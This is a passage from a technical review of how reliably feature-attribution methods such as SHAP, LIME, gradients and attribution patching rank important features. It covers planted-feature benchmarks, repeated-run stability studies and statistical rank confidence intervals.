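The gradient has an advantage here because the test compares scores for individual cases with the set of features that matter to the model overall. In a linear model, the gradient gives a relevant feature the same score in every case, even though the feature's contribution is close to zero in some of them. If ten relevant features have standard normal values and coefficients of 1, the smallest of their ten contributions averages about 0.11 in absolute size. An irrelevant feature with a slightly noisy score can easily rank above a feature that contributes so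 little. The relevant feature's low score is correct for that case, but the test counts it as a mistake.

*ChaosMining* (2024) makes the search harder by adding 100 noise features to the few that determine the outcome. It compares the gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and feature ablation (a form of occlusion) on small neural networks, usually with 10,000 examples. It scores each method by the share of the *k* important features that appear in its top *k*. The absolute gradient consistently did best, and every method recovered more of the important features when the model was more accurate. Some of the low scores are therefore due to the model's failure to learn rather than to the attribution method.

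The noise features may still have a correct order within a particular network. Wider networks predicted less accurately in these experiments, possibly because they memorized the noise features. If so, those features affect the network's output, some more than others. A ranking of them could then be correct for that network, though it would be irrelevant to the problem the network was trained to solve.

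In the image version, a small photograph inside a larger background determines the label. The gradient again usually did best. Two of the eight network designs, AlexNet and VGG13, never learned the task and performed at chance, so an attribution method had nothing to recover from them. The scoring method compares the smallest rectangle around the top-ranked pixels with the true position of the photograph, so one stray pixel in a corner can spoil an otherwise good result.

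The *xaitimesynth* package (Baer, 2026) makes such experiments easier to repeat. It plants a class-specific pattern in a known window of a time series and measures how well an attribution locates it, so it too mainly tests whether the attribution finds the right region.

### Putting the relevant features in order

A method can find the relevant features without ranking them correctly. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested six methods on black-and-white silhouettes of the FunnyBirds. One of their measures checks whether important pixels get higher scores than randomly chosen ones, with 0.5 expected by chance. Another scales the true and estimated scores to sum to 1 and measures how much they overlap, with 1 being a perfect match:

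| Method | Separating important pixels | Overlap with the true scores |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| RISE | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Gradient | 0.50 | 0.38 |

LIME was the best at separating the important pixels from the rest but had the lowest overlap. Both LIME and Kernel SHAP first divided the image into segments, which largely separated the bird from the background, so they could find the bird but did poorly at dividing the credit among its parts. The differences in overlap between methods are small compared with the variation between images, so the second column doesn't show which method is best.

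Koenen and Wright's simulation with weak, medium and strong effects gives some evidence that certain methods are more accurate for more important features. Using 200 trained networks, they correlated each feature's scores across 1,000 test cases with its true contributions. The correlation was higher for stronger effects with methods that had a suitable reference and with those based on Shapley values. Shapley-based methods tended to do best on the weak and medium effects. The gradient was excellent at finding relevant features, but its correlations for continuous features varied widely around zero. A score that is the same for every test case can show that a feature is relevant, but it can't reflect how the feature's contribution changes between cases.

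These correlations support the claim that scores follow the true effects more closely when the effects are large. This may be partly because the networks learned the large effects better. The correlations don't test the ranking directly. If a method halved all of one feature's scores, their correlation with the feature's true contributions would stay the same, but the feature could fall several places in the ranking.

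The correct order can also depend on how researchers define importance. For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a network to predict whether this sum exceeds 0.6:

$$0.5\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)$$

In one test, a feature's true importance was defined as the change in the network's output when the feature decreases by 0.01. The gradient had an overlap of 0.98 with this true importance, compared with 0.64 for integrated gradients and 0.60 for Kernel SHAP.

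That result is close to guaranteed, because a very small step changes the output by almost exactly the gradient times the size of the step. Suppose *x*₁ is 0.9 and *x*₂ is 0.5. The first term of the sum is 0.49 and the second is 0.18, so *x*₁ contributes more compared with a reference of zero. But the sine curve is nearly flat at *x*₁ = 0.9. Lowering *x*₁ by 0.01 reduces the sum by only about 0.001, while lowering *x*₂ by 0.01 reduces it by about 0.003. The benchmark therefore counts *x*₂ as more important, and penalizes methods that correctly rank *x*₁ higher for its contribution compared with zero.

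### Adding near-copies of a feature

Correlated features can make even the order of strong features unreliable, as the theory of interchangeable features predicts. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *MCIR*, tested this by simulating a household's electricity use from four features: the base load, heating and cooling, the refrigerator, and solar power. The base load had by far the largest coefficient. They then added 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies of the base load, each with a little random noise, and checked whether the four original features stayed in the same order.

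They compared three global scores. *Mutual information* measures how much a feature on its own reveals about the model's output. Their own score, MCIR, measures how much a feature adds to what its most correlated neighbors already reveal. PCIR is an earlier relative of MCIR that ignores those neighbors. Their results use Kendall's correlation, which can be converted into the average number of pairs, out of six, that changed order:

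| Copies added | MCIR | Mutual information | PCIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 4 | 3 |

A random reordering would reverse three pairs on average, so with ten or more copies, the mutual information and PCIR rankings agreed with their original versions no better than chance. The three features other than the base load form only three pairs, so at least one of four reversals must involve the base load.

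The mutual information score changed even though it depends only on one feature and the model's output. Adding other columns can affect it only by changing the model or through estimation error, and the experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

MCIR was more stable, but it may not have kept the base load in first place. MCIR can give a low score to a feature with many near-copies because the feature adds almost no information beyond theirs, even when the model depends heavily on the information they share. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that with exact duplicates, statistical dependence alone can't identify the original. The comparison leaves out SHAP, so it doesn't show how much SHAP's ranking would shift.

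They also tested how well different scores pick out four core features among correlated stand-ins. Over ten runs, MCIR ranked an average of 3.3 core features in its top four. The average was 3.1 for a score that measures how much worse predictions get without a feature, and only 1.5 for *Shapley effects*, which divide the variance of the output among correlated features. Shapley effects gave 66% of the total credit to the stand-ins. Yet removing features in Shapley order reduced accuracy about as fast as removing them in MCIR's order (0.68 against 0.66, where higher means a faster drop). A ranking can thus do well on a deletion test even when it misses most of the core features.

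### Measuring the true effect of every attention head

Researchers don't need to plant features if they can measure every true effect, as they can for the attention heads of a language model. They can then compare an estimated ranking with the exact one, from first place to last. Attention heads are internal components, not inputs, so the results don't carry over directly to rankings of words or pixels.

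*Activation patching* replaces one head's output with its output on a contrasting prompt, such as the same sentence with two names swapped, and records the change in the model's prediction. Measuring every head's effect this way requires a separate run for each head. *Attribution patching* computes the gradient once and estimates each head's effect by multiplying the gradient by the change in that head's output.

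In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the two on several models and tasks. In the name task, the model must identify who receives something in a sentence about two people. In the number task, it must give a number greater than a given one, and in the fact task, it must state a fact such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

| Model and task | Heads | Kendall, all heads | NDCG, top 5 | Top-5 overlap on single prompts |
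|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 144 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 88% |
| GPT-2, numbers | 144 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 70% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 384 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 82% |
| Pythia-410M, numbers | 384 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 74% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 208 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 87% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 208 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 1,024 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 78% |

*NDCG* (normalized discounted cumulative gain) gives more credit for correct items near the top of a list. The values here match a version that checks only whether each head belongs to the true top five. Under that version, 1.00 means all five heads are correct, in any order, while 0.87 means four are correct and 0.72 means three. Kendall's correlation and NDCG both use scores averaged over many prompts.

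With averaged scores, the top five were mostly right even when the full ranking was poor. For Pythia on the name task, the Kendall correlation was 0.35, which means about a third of all pairs of heads were in the wrong order, but the estimated top five were the correct five.

Rankings for single prompts were less reliable, especially on the fact task. Gemma had the highest full-ranking correlation in the table, but its estimated top five heads for a typical prompt included fewer than half of the true top five. For Pythia on the same task, the overlap was 31%. This is far better than the 1% to 2% expected by chance, but too low to trust the top of a single prompt's ranking.

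Even a very important head can end up far down the list. On the name task, one GPT-2 head had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. In that analysis, which used 50 prompts, the estimated top ten contained eight of the true top ten. (Zhang and Wang also report a perfect top-ten NDCG for this task, which must come from a different calculation, since a missing head would lower it.)

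The error arises because the model's output doesn't change linearly with a head's output. Zhang and Wang added a correction for this curvature, which moved the head up to 12th place and raised the top-ten overlap from 80% to 90%. The Kendall correlation over all heads hardly changed, so the improvement would not have shown up there. On Pythia's name task, the simplest version of the correction overshot, and the number of correct heads in the top five fell from five to three.

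Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four GPT-2 components accounted for 80% of attribution patching's total error in one example, and that a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. Averaging over more prompts reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't remove an error that keeps the same sign. On the fact task, Zhang et al. estimated the recurring errors from exact measurements on a few prompts and subtracted them, which reduced the error in the average effects by 75% to 79% for two models. On the name task, the same procedure increased the error by 52% for one of the models.

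Reducing the average error in the estimates doesn't necessarily improve the top ten. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues ranked individual neurons in Gemma-2-9B, which has up to 14,336 per layer. They measured 256 neurons per layer exactly, including those with the largest estimates, and used some of these measurements to correct the estimates for the rest. The correction reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time only on checking the largest estimates. But both approaches found nearly all of the true top ten, because both measured the leading candidates exactly.

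## What happens to each part of the ranking when the explanation is repeated

The most direct way to find out which parts of a ranking are reliable is to compute it again and see which inputs change position. Some researchers keep the model and rerun only the explanation, so any changes come from random sampling in the attribution method. Others also retrain the model, so the changes also reflect differences between equally good models. Their results appear to conflict about every part of the ranking, mostly because the studies varied different things and measured agreement in different ways.

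### The same model with new background data

SHAP fills in missing features with values from background data, usually a random sample of the training set. In *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested how much the choice of sample matters. They trained one neural network to predict deaths in intensive care from 21 inputs, such as age, heart rate and platelet count. Keeping that network fixed, they drew 100 random background sets of each size, from 100 to 1,000 patients, and used each set to rank the inputs by their total absolute SHAP score over 13,476 hospital admissions.

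They split each ranking into quarters and compared every pair of rankings using two measures. The first was the Jaccard overlap within each quarter, which ignores order. The second was *p*^(1/4), where *p* is the share of neighboring pairs in one ranking that are also neighbors, in the same order, in the other.

| Measure | Background size | Top quarter | Upper middle | Lower middle | Bottom quarter |
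|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set overlap | 100 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Set overlap | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Exact order | 100 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Exact order | 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The bottom quarter was the steadiest on both measures, and the upper middle was the least steady. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important inputs more reliably than the moderately important ones.

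For set overlap, much of this pattern comes from how the quarters divide the list. Features can leave the top quarter only by moving down, but they can leave the upper middle by moving up or down. Suppose that features cross only into neighboring quarters. With 100 background patients, crossings between the top quarter and the upper middle then reduce the overlap of each by 0.10, and crossings between the lower middle and the bottom quarter reduce it by 0.05. Crossings between the two middle quarters must account for the rest of their loss, which is 0.12 for each. Features therefore crossed the boundary below the top quarter almost as often as the one in the middle of the list, and the top quarter has higher overlap than the upper middle mainly because it has one boundary instead of two. The bottom quarter also has only one boundary, but fewer features crossed it, so its membership was more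 stable than the top quarter's.

The exact-order scores overstate how well the rankings agree, because taking the fourth root raises them. With five or six features in a quarter, a single matching pair of neighboring features gives a score of at least 0.67. The top quarter's average of 0.48 therefore means that at least 28% of the comparisons had no matching pair there. In the upper-middle quarter, this share was at least 59%. These figures are for 100 background patients, the number SHAP's documentation suggests.

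The bottom of the ranking probably stays steady because some inputs' scores are less noisy than others. The platelet score varied about 25 times as much from run to run as the temperature score. If low-ranked inputs tend to have little noise, they can keep their order, as G and H did in the earlier example with proportional noise.

Using ten times as much background data made the computation take ten times as long. It reduced the variance of the scores by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the input, but raised the overlap of the top quarter only from 0.90 to 0.94. The study covers one dataset and one network, so the exact pattern may not hold for others.

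### How far down neighboring scores stay apart

Dividing a ranking into quarters doesn't show at which rank it stops being reliable. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, address this by running an explanation 50 times and estimating the distribution of each feature's score. They then measure how far apart two distributions *p* and *q* are:

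$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p(x),q(x))\,dx}{\int \max(p(x),q(x))\,dx}$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The features are sorted by average score, and *k-stability* is the size of the largest top group in which every two features are at least a distance *l* apart:

$$k = \max\{\,s : d(p_i,p_j) \ge l \text{ for every two features } i, j \text{ in the top } s\,\}$$

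Conti and colleagues use *l* = 0.9. They show that if the scores have normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, the distance depends only on the gap:

$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\text{gap}}{2\sigma}$$

A distance of 0.9 then requires a gap of 2.67σ. According to the swap formula from the section on large and small scores, two features with that gap have a 3% chance of swapping places in any one run. In the eight-feature model with noise of 0.02, the gap has to be at least 0.053. A, B and C are that far apart, but C and D are only 0.05 apart, so the ranking is 3-stable. That result applies to a single run, and the order of scores averaged over all 50 runs would be reliable further down the ranking.

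The experiments tested LIME, SHAP and DiCE on 50 inputs from each of four small tabular datasets, with random scores as a control. DiCE looks for altered inputs that would change the prediction, and scores each feature by how often it needs to change. Averaged over the inputs, the least important features were less well separated than the more important ones. In tests with artificial features, *k* fell as more features were packed into the same range of importance.

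For a random forest predicting heart disease, SHAP had a higher *k* than LIME on 64% of inputs and a lower one on 26%. DiCE was barely better than random scores on some datasets. On the customer-churn data, DiCE and the random scores had the same *k* for 96% of inputs.

A larger group of top features is sometimes easier to separate from the rest than a smaller one. On the churn data, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from all the others for about 60% of inputs, but its top four for only about 30%, probably because the gap after sixth place was larger than the gap after fourth. Someone who needs a short list of important features could therefore do better with six than with four, even if the order within the six is unreliable.

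The measure has a weakness when features have very different amounts of noise. Two features with the same average score have no correct order, but if one is about 12 times as noisy as the other, the distance between their distributions reaches 0.9 and K-stability counts their order as reliable. Conti and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and the 25-fold difference between platelets and temperature in the hospital data suggests that such differences in noise occur.

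### Rankings for a single prediction

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, the study in which the distances between scores looked negligible while the top three features kept changing, also measured how often *first* place changed. The researchers explained each prediction five times with Kernel SHAP, using 100 random background rows each time. These are the results for one type of model, a transformer adapted to tabular data:

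| Dataset | Features | Two runs disagree on first place | Five runs don't all agree on first place | Two runs have different top threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 4% | 8% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 6% | 11% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 43% | 68% | 49% |
| Arrhythmia | 278 | 36% | 55% | about 80% |

On German Credit and Diabetes, most changes in the top three didn't affect first place and could be harmless swaps between features with similar scores. On Give Me Some Credit, which has only ten features, two runs ranked different features first almost half the time. The top two changed in 53% of comparisons, slightly more often than the top three, so the instability wasn't only around third place.

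The researchers think the scores on this dataset are close together. Only 6.7% of the borrowers had serious payment problems, and if the model gives most people a low risk, no feature has to contribute much. This would also explain why confident predictions didn't always have stable explanations. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% chance of being a bad risk, but no feature made the top three in more than three of the five runs. Credit history ranked anywhere from 3rd to 11th.

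The top three changed less often with more background data. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,600 reduced changes in the top three from 49% of comparisons to 19%. When the background contained all the training data, the changes almost disappeared on Diabetes, but about 9% to 13% of comparisons for neural models on German Credit still had different top threes. Kernel SHAP sampled at most 1,024 of the 65,536 possible subsets of 16 features.

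Texts have far more features. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, explained the predictions of BERT, a language model, on 500 restaurant reviews, using five random seeds and no retraining. They compared Kernel SHAP with a method that adds the tokens one at a time in random orders:

| Method | Samples | Spearman | Shared features in top 5 | Mean squared error | Seconds per review |
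|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 25 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Kernel SHAP | 200 | 0.16 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 3 |
| Kernel SHAP | 2,000 | 0.37 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 33 |
| Kernel SHAP | 8,000 | 0.63 | 3.7 | 0.01 | 123 |
| Random orders | 25 | 0.84 | 3.4 | 0.01 | 184 |

With 200 samples, a common choice, two runs shared about one of their top five tokens. Longer texts had less stable rankings. With 25 samples, Kernel SHAP had the smallest squared difference between runs but an almost random order, so comparing scores again hides the instability of the ranking. A ranking can be more stable over the whole list but less stable at the top. In the last two rows, the random orders gave a much higher correlation than Kernel SHAP with 8,000 samples, but slightly fewer shared tokens in the top five.

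### The freight study

The next studies also retrain the model. The models in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* predict whether a shipment of medical supplies will travel by air or by truck and ship. The data cover 5,964 shipments with 47 features: the quantity, value, unit price and weight of the goods, plus yes-or-no indicators for 38 destination countries and five product groups.

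The researchers trained a linear model, three neural networks and two tree ensembles (a random forest and a gradient-boosted model). They repeated this 20 times, with a new random split of the data each time, and used Kernel SHAP to explain 100 test shipments per model. Each feature's global score was its average absolute score over those shipments. The 20 repetitions gave 190 pairs of rankings for each model.

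The tree ensembles had mediocre correlations over all 47 features, but their top five features were the most stable. Two retrainings of a tree ensemble typically shared four or all five top features (overlaps of 0.80 and 0.76), while two retrainings of the basic neural network shared two or three (0.38).

The choice of shipments to explain probably adds to the noise among the near-zero features. Fourteen of the 38 countries had fewer than 20 shipments in the whole dataset, so a random sample of 100 shipments will usually include none from any particular one of them. A rare country's score therefore depends partly on whether the sample includes one of its shipments, which makes the order of these countries close to arbitrary. Quantity and weight are less affected because every shipment has a value for both.

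The researchers averaged each model's scores over all 20 retrainings before comparing different types of model, so noise in individual runs can't explain much of the low top-five overlap between them (0.44 on average). The linear model and the two smaller networks relied heavily on the destination, especially Nigeria and Zambia. The tree ensembles and the largest network relied more on quantity, price, weight and value. All the models had similar accuracy, from 83.3% for the smallest network to 86.8% for the random forest.

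A deletion test helps to show whether these disagreements come from the models or from errors in the explanations. The researchers replaced the top five features with their average values and measured how far the predicted probability of air transport moved. They averaged the results over the six models:

| Deleted features | Change with average values | Predictions flipped | Change with random real values |
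|---|---|---|---|
| Top five by SHAP | 18.3 points | 22.5% | 19.3 points |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 points | 17.8% | 17.9 points |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 5.2% | 5.9 points |

Replacing SHAP's top five features with their average values had about four times the effect of replacing five random features. Averages don't suit yes-or-no features, because no real shipment has a value of 12% for "Nigerian". The researchers also tried drawing replacements from each feature's real values, which reduced the ratio to 3.3. This method can still create impossible shipments with two destinations.

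Deleting SHAP's top five features changed every model by at least 14.0 points, while random deletion changed none by more than 7.2. The disagreement between the models' explanations therefore reflected real differences in which features the models depended on. But a deletion test with a single *k* can't check the order within the top five or among the other 42.

### When the top holds, and when it doesn't

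The top of the ranking was also stable in a study of credit-card defaults. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 gradient-boosted models with different random seeds on data from 30,000 accounts in Taiwan and ranked 79 features. The credit limit came first in 96 models and second in the other four. A two-month payment delay in the most recent month came second in 93. Ranks varied more further down, where the feature with the fifth-best average rank came anywhere from 4th to 9th.

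Features in the middle of the ranking moved much more. One feature, recording whether the customer had used revolving credit in August, took 25 different positions between 15th and 61st. At the bottom, the indicator for an eight-month delay in April ranked last in all 100 models.

That last result is weak evidence that SHAP can rank unimportant features. Only 2 of the 30,000 accounts had an eight-month delay in April, so the models probably never used the indicator. Its score would then be zero every time, and if several features score zero, their order depends on how the software breaks ties. The feature that was usually second from last ranked 78th in 99 models and 54th in the other, which is consistent with only one model having used it.

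Lin and Wang summarize the agreement with *Kendall's W*, which compares many rankings at once and is 1 when they are all identical. With *m* rankings, it is related to the average Spearman correlation between pairs of them:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

The value of 0.9775 corresponds to an average correlation of 0.977. So one feature can move across 46 places even when the correlation over the whole list is nearly perfect.

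The top of the ranking was much less stable in a study of virus infections. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to recognize infected lung cells from measurements of their proteins, lipids and metabolites (small molecules involved in metabolism). One dataset had only 60 samples but more than 5,000 molecules. The researchers trained each network ten times, with different random starting weights and random *dropout*, which switches off parts of the network during training.

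Some of the molecules with the best average ranks were in the top 1% in one run and near the middle in another. Other molecules usually ranked low but occasionally ranked near the top, so anyone who trained a single network could have picked one of them for further study. The networks still classified the held-out samples from this dataset perfectly in every run.

The rankings could vary this much because many different sets of molecules allowed good predictions. On a harder task with four kinds of samples, a random forest given only the 10% of molecules that SHAP ranked highest performed about as well as the networks had with all of them. So a list can be good enough for prediction even though another run would have produced a different one.

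They also added up to 4,000 columns of random numbers to the metabolite data. In one of their network designs, the more columns they added, the more the ranking of the real molecules changed. Important metabolites fell behind proteins, even though the real measurements were the same. Resizing the layers to compensate helped with one network size and made the problem worse with another.

Feature rankings for speech models also changed when the model was retrained. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues trained the same speech model with nine seeds on each of several tasks, with accuracies of at least 99%. They compared the top 20% of features for each recording, where random rankings would share about 20% of those features. In most cases, two models shared less than 60% of their top features, a Jaccard overlap below 0.43.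 With LIME, agreement was often barely better than random.

Adding up the scores within each word afterward didn't help much. Removing whole words from the recording and measuring the effect worked much better, but only for recognizing spoken commands, which depend on particular words. Clues to a speaker's identity are spread over the whole recording, and each model can rely on different ones.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

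The table compares five of the studies. All except *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* ranked features by their average score over many inputs.

| Study | What changed between runs | Features | Steadier part | Less steady part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Background data | 21 | Bottom quarter | Upper middle |
| *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* | Background data and sampled subsets | 8 to 278 | First place, on two datasets | First place, on two others |
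| *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* | Training data, model and explained shipments | 47 | Top five, for tree ensembles | Tail |
| Lin and Wang | Random seed of the model | 79 | Both ends | Middle |
| Claborne and colleagues | Starting weights and dropout | Thousands | Neither end fully | Some of the top molecules |

Findings about the tail conflict mostly because the low-ranked features differ between datasets. The lowest-ranked credit features probably have scores of exactly zero, and they keep their ranks because those scores don't change. The lowest-ranked intensive-care inputs probably have small scores with little noise. In the freight data, the tail contains dozens of country indicators with small but nonzero scores that vary with the sample. Only the intensive-care data offer evidence that a method can rank small, nonzero scores consistently.

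Measuring overlap by quarters can show that the middle of the ranking is less stable than the ends, though part of that difference arises because the middle quarters have two boundaries and the end quarters have one. A correlation over the whole ranking can't show where the changes are. For example, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports average Spearman correlations of 0.990 for random forests trained on elite football data with different seeds, and 0.909 for neural networks. The freight study's random forest had a correlation of only 0.79, but that was because of changes in the tail of its ranking, so the lower figure doesn't mean that its most important features were less stable than the football model's.

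Studies disagree about whether the top of the ranking is stable partly because they had different amounts of data per feature. The credit study had about 380 accounts for each feature, while the smaller virus dataset had more than 80 features (molecules) for each sample. With so few samples, a network can fit the data equally well using many different combinations of molecules. The type of model also matters. In the freight study, the top five features were stable for the tree ensembles but unstable for a basic neural network trained on the same data.

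But a large dataset only helps with variation from training. Give Me Some Credit had 45,000 rows and ten features, and the top-ranked feature still often changed when the explanation was rerun on the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compared the two sources of variation by changing either the model's seed or the explanation's seed. Retraining usually caused more disagreement on the smaller datasets, while rerunning the explanation did on the larger ones. With a small dataset, it therefore makes sense to look first at variation from the model, and with a large one, to start by increasing the number of samples in the explanation.

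Nearly interchangeable features can swap places when the model is retrained, however much data there is. In a loan example from Caraker and colleagues, income and debt-to-income ratio can each come first in about half of the retrained models. The credit limit's stable first place in the credit-card study is reassuring for that model, but it may only mean that no other feature was a close substitute.

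### A stable ranking can be wrong

SHAP rankings become nearly identical from run to run when the random background rows are replaced with cluster centers, which each represent a group of similar rows. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* compared both methods on the Give Me Some Credit dataset with explanations that used all of the training data as background. For a decision tree, the top three inputs differed from those of the full-data explanation in 89% of cases with cluster centers, but in only 6% with random rows. Someone who checked only stability would have chosen cluster centers, because their rankings were much more consistent.

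Rankings computed with a smaller background may be accurate for a comparison with typical groups of borrowers, since a different background defines a different comparison. But they are poor estimates of the rankings SHAP would give with the full data, which is what most users of a smaller background want.

Two methods can also be stable and disagree with each other. *The best way to select features?* (2020) compared LIME and SHAP on artificial data with 10 informative, 10 redundant and 20 pure noise features. In 100 repetitions, LIME put the same redundant feature first every time, while SHAP put a different redundant feature first about 80 times. LIME's perfect consistency doesn't make its choice better. LIME was more stable near the top of the ranking, but SHAP was more stable when the comparison included most of the features.

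Removing the randomness makes a ranking stable but not necessarily accurate. Yang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the Shapley values of a text's tokens directly, which takes less than 0.05 seconds per text. The model gives the same scores every time, so if it learned a wrong score for a word, repeating the explanation would not reveal the error. Conti and colleagues similarly point out that any method that always returns the same distinct scores has the maximum k-stability, even if those scores are arbitrary.

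A ranking can also change with retraining and still be a good guide to the individual network it explains. In the freight study, the basic neural network's top five features often changed when it was retrained, but deleting the top five affected its predictions far more than deleting random features did. The rankings were still poor guides to which features matter for freight in general.

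## How to compute the uncertainty of a rank

Running an explanation many times shows directly which features change places. But people often have just one table of scores and want to know how much to trust its order. Putting an error bar on each score doesn't give the uncertainty of its rank.

Suppose each of the eight contributions in the eight-feature model is an estimate with a standard error of 0.02, so every 95% error bar extends 0.039 in both directions. Although their error bars are equally long, A's rank is practically certain because A is 0.18 ahead of the nearest feature, while F's rank is uncertain because four other features are within 0.03 of it.

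Comparing two features requires the uncertainty of the difference between their scores, because their error bars can overlap even when the difference is significant. D's bar runs from 0.041 to 0.119 and H's from −0.019 to 0.059, so they overlap. But the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 0.02√2, or 0.028. The gap of 0.06 between D and H is 2.1 times as large, which is significant at the 5% level. Comparing every pair also requires a correction for multiple tests, because eight features form 28 pairs, and testing each at 5% gives 28 chances of a false result.

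Another shortcut is the *bootstrap*, which resamples the data many times, ranks the features each time, and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of each feature's ranks. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) tried this on simulated scores in *Confident Feature Ranking* and found that in some settings the ranges missed true ranks too often. Ties are one likely reason. If 20 features have equal true scores, each one's range should cover all 20 places. But one of them will get the highest observed score by chance, and because resampling starts from the observed scores, its range will typically reach only to around the middle of the list.

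### Testing every pair

Neuhof and Benjamini's own method gives every feature a rank confidence interval. It works as follows:

1. Make a table with one row per repetition and one column per feature. For a global SHAP score, each row holds the absolute SHAP values for one data point, and the average of a column is that feature's global score.
2. For each pair of features, subtract one column from the other and use a t-test to check whether the average difference could be zero.
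3. Correct the results for the number of tests.
4. For each feature, count how many others score significantly higher and how many score significantly lower.

With *n* features, the interval for feature *j* then runs from

$$1 + \#\{\text{features significantly above } j\} \quad\text{to}\quad n - \#\{\text{features significantly below } j\}$$

In the eight-feature model, the simplest correction (*Bonferroni*) divides the 5% by 28. Two features then differ significantly if the gap is at least 3.12 standard errors, or about 0.088:

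| Feature | Score | Significantly above it | Significantly below it | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | none | B to H | 1 |
| B | 0.22 | A | C to H | 2 |
| C | 0.13 | A, B | G, H | 3 to 6 |
| D | 0.08 | A, B | none | 3 to 8 |
| E | 0.06 | A, B | none | 3 to 8 |
| F | 0.05 | A, B | none | 3 to 8 |
| G | 0.04 | A, B, C | none | 4 to 8 |
| H | 0.02 | A, B, C | none | 4 to 8 |

B only just keeps second place, because its lead over C is 0.09. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction, which becomes less strict as more pairs pass, but here the same 15 pairs would pass.

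The intervals are *simultaneous*, so there is at least a 95% chance that all eight contain the true ranks. An interval can miss its true rank only if some test put a pair of features in the wrong order, and the correction keeps the chance of any such error below 5%. Simultaneous intervals stay valid even if someone picks out the interesting features after seeing the results. They also identify the candidates for the top *k*, which are the features whose intervals reach place *k* or higher. The candidates for the top three here are A to F, so this analysis rules out only G and H.

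Subtracting the columns row by row matters when the scores' errors are correlated. If every two scores had errors with a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of a difference would fall from 0.028 to 0.009, and a gap of 0.028 would be enough to separate two inputs. C would be 3rd, D 4th or 5th, and H 7th or 8th, even though the error bars on the scores would be as long as before. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, their intervals were narrower than those of an earlier method designed for independent scores, and the advantage grew with the correlation.

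They also give a real example, a model that predicts hourly bike rentals from seven features. From 50 data points, the 90% intervals were:

| Feature | Global SHAP score | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3 to 4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 3 to 5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 4 to 5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 7 |

The method confirms the top two and bottom two places but not the middle three. This is consistent with the results from 1,000 separate samples of 50 data points each, where working day ranked just above month in 69% of the samples and just below it in 29%.

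### When the intervals are too wide or too narrow

The intervals are usually wider than necessary. In most simulations, intervals with a nominal 90% guarantee had nearly 100% coverage. Features that the model ignores get very wide intervals, as they should. In a model with 118 features, 31 had a score of exactly zero, and each of those got an interval covering all of the last 31 places.

The guarantee can also fail badly. In one simulation, the SHAP values had an extremely long tail, so a few rare data points largely determined a feature's average. The intervals based on Holm's correction were all correct in only 8% of repetitions with 100 data points and 1% with 3,000, instead of the guaranteed 90%. A correction based on resampling raised these figures to 63% and 14%.

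Neuhof and Benjamini recommend replacing the t-test with a robust test in such cases. But many robust tests compare medians or averages that leave out extreme values, so they measure importance differently from the mean. A feature that matters enormously for a few people could have a higher mean score than another feature but a lower median. Anyone using these intervals should therefore plot the row-by-row differences first.

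### Confirming only the top places

Intervals for every feature require a test of every pair, and with 20 features there are 190 pairs. Goldwasser and Hooker get more statistical power by making fewer claims. Their first procedure confirms places in order, starting from the top:

1. Test the feature with the highest score against every feature below it. It must beat all of them at the chosen significance level.
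2. If it does, test the second feature against every feature below it in the same way.
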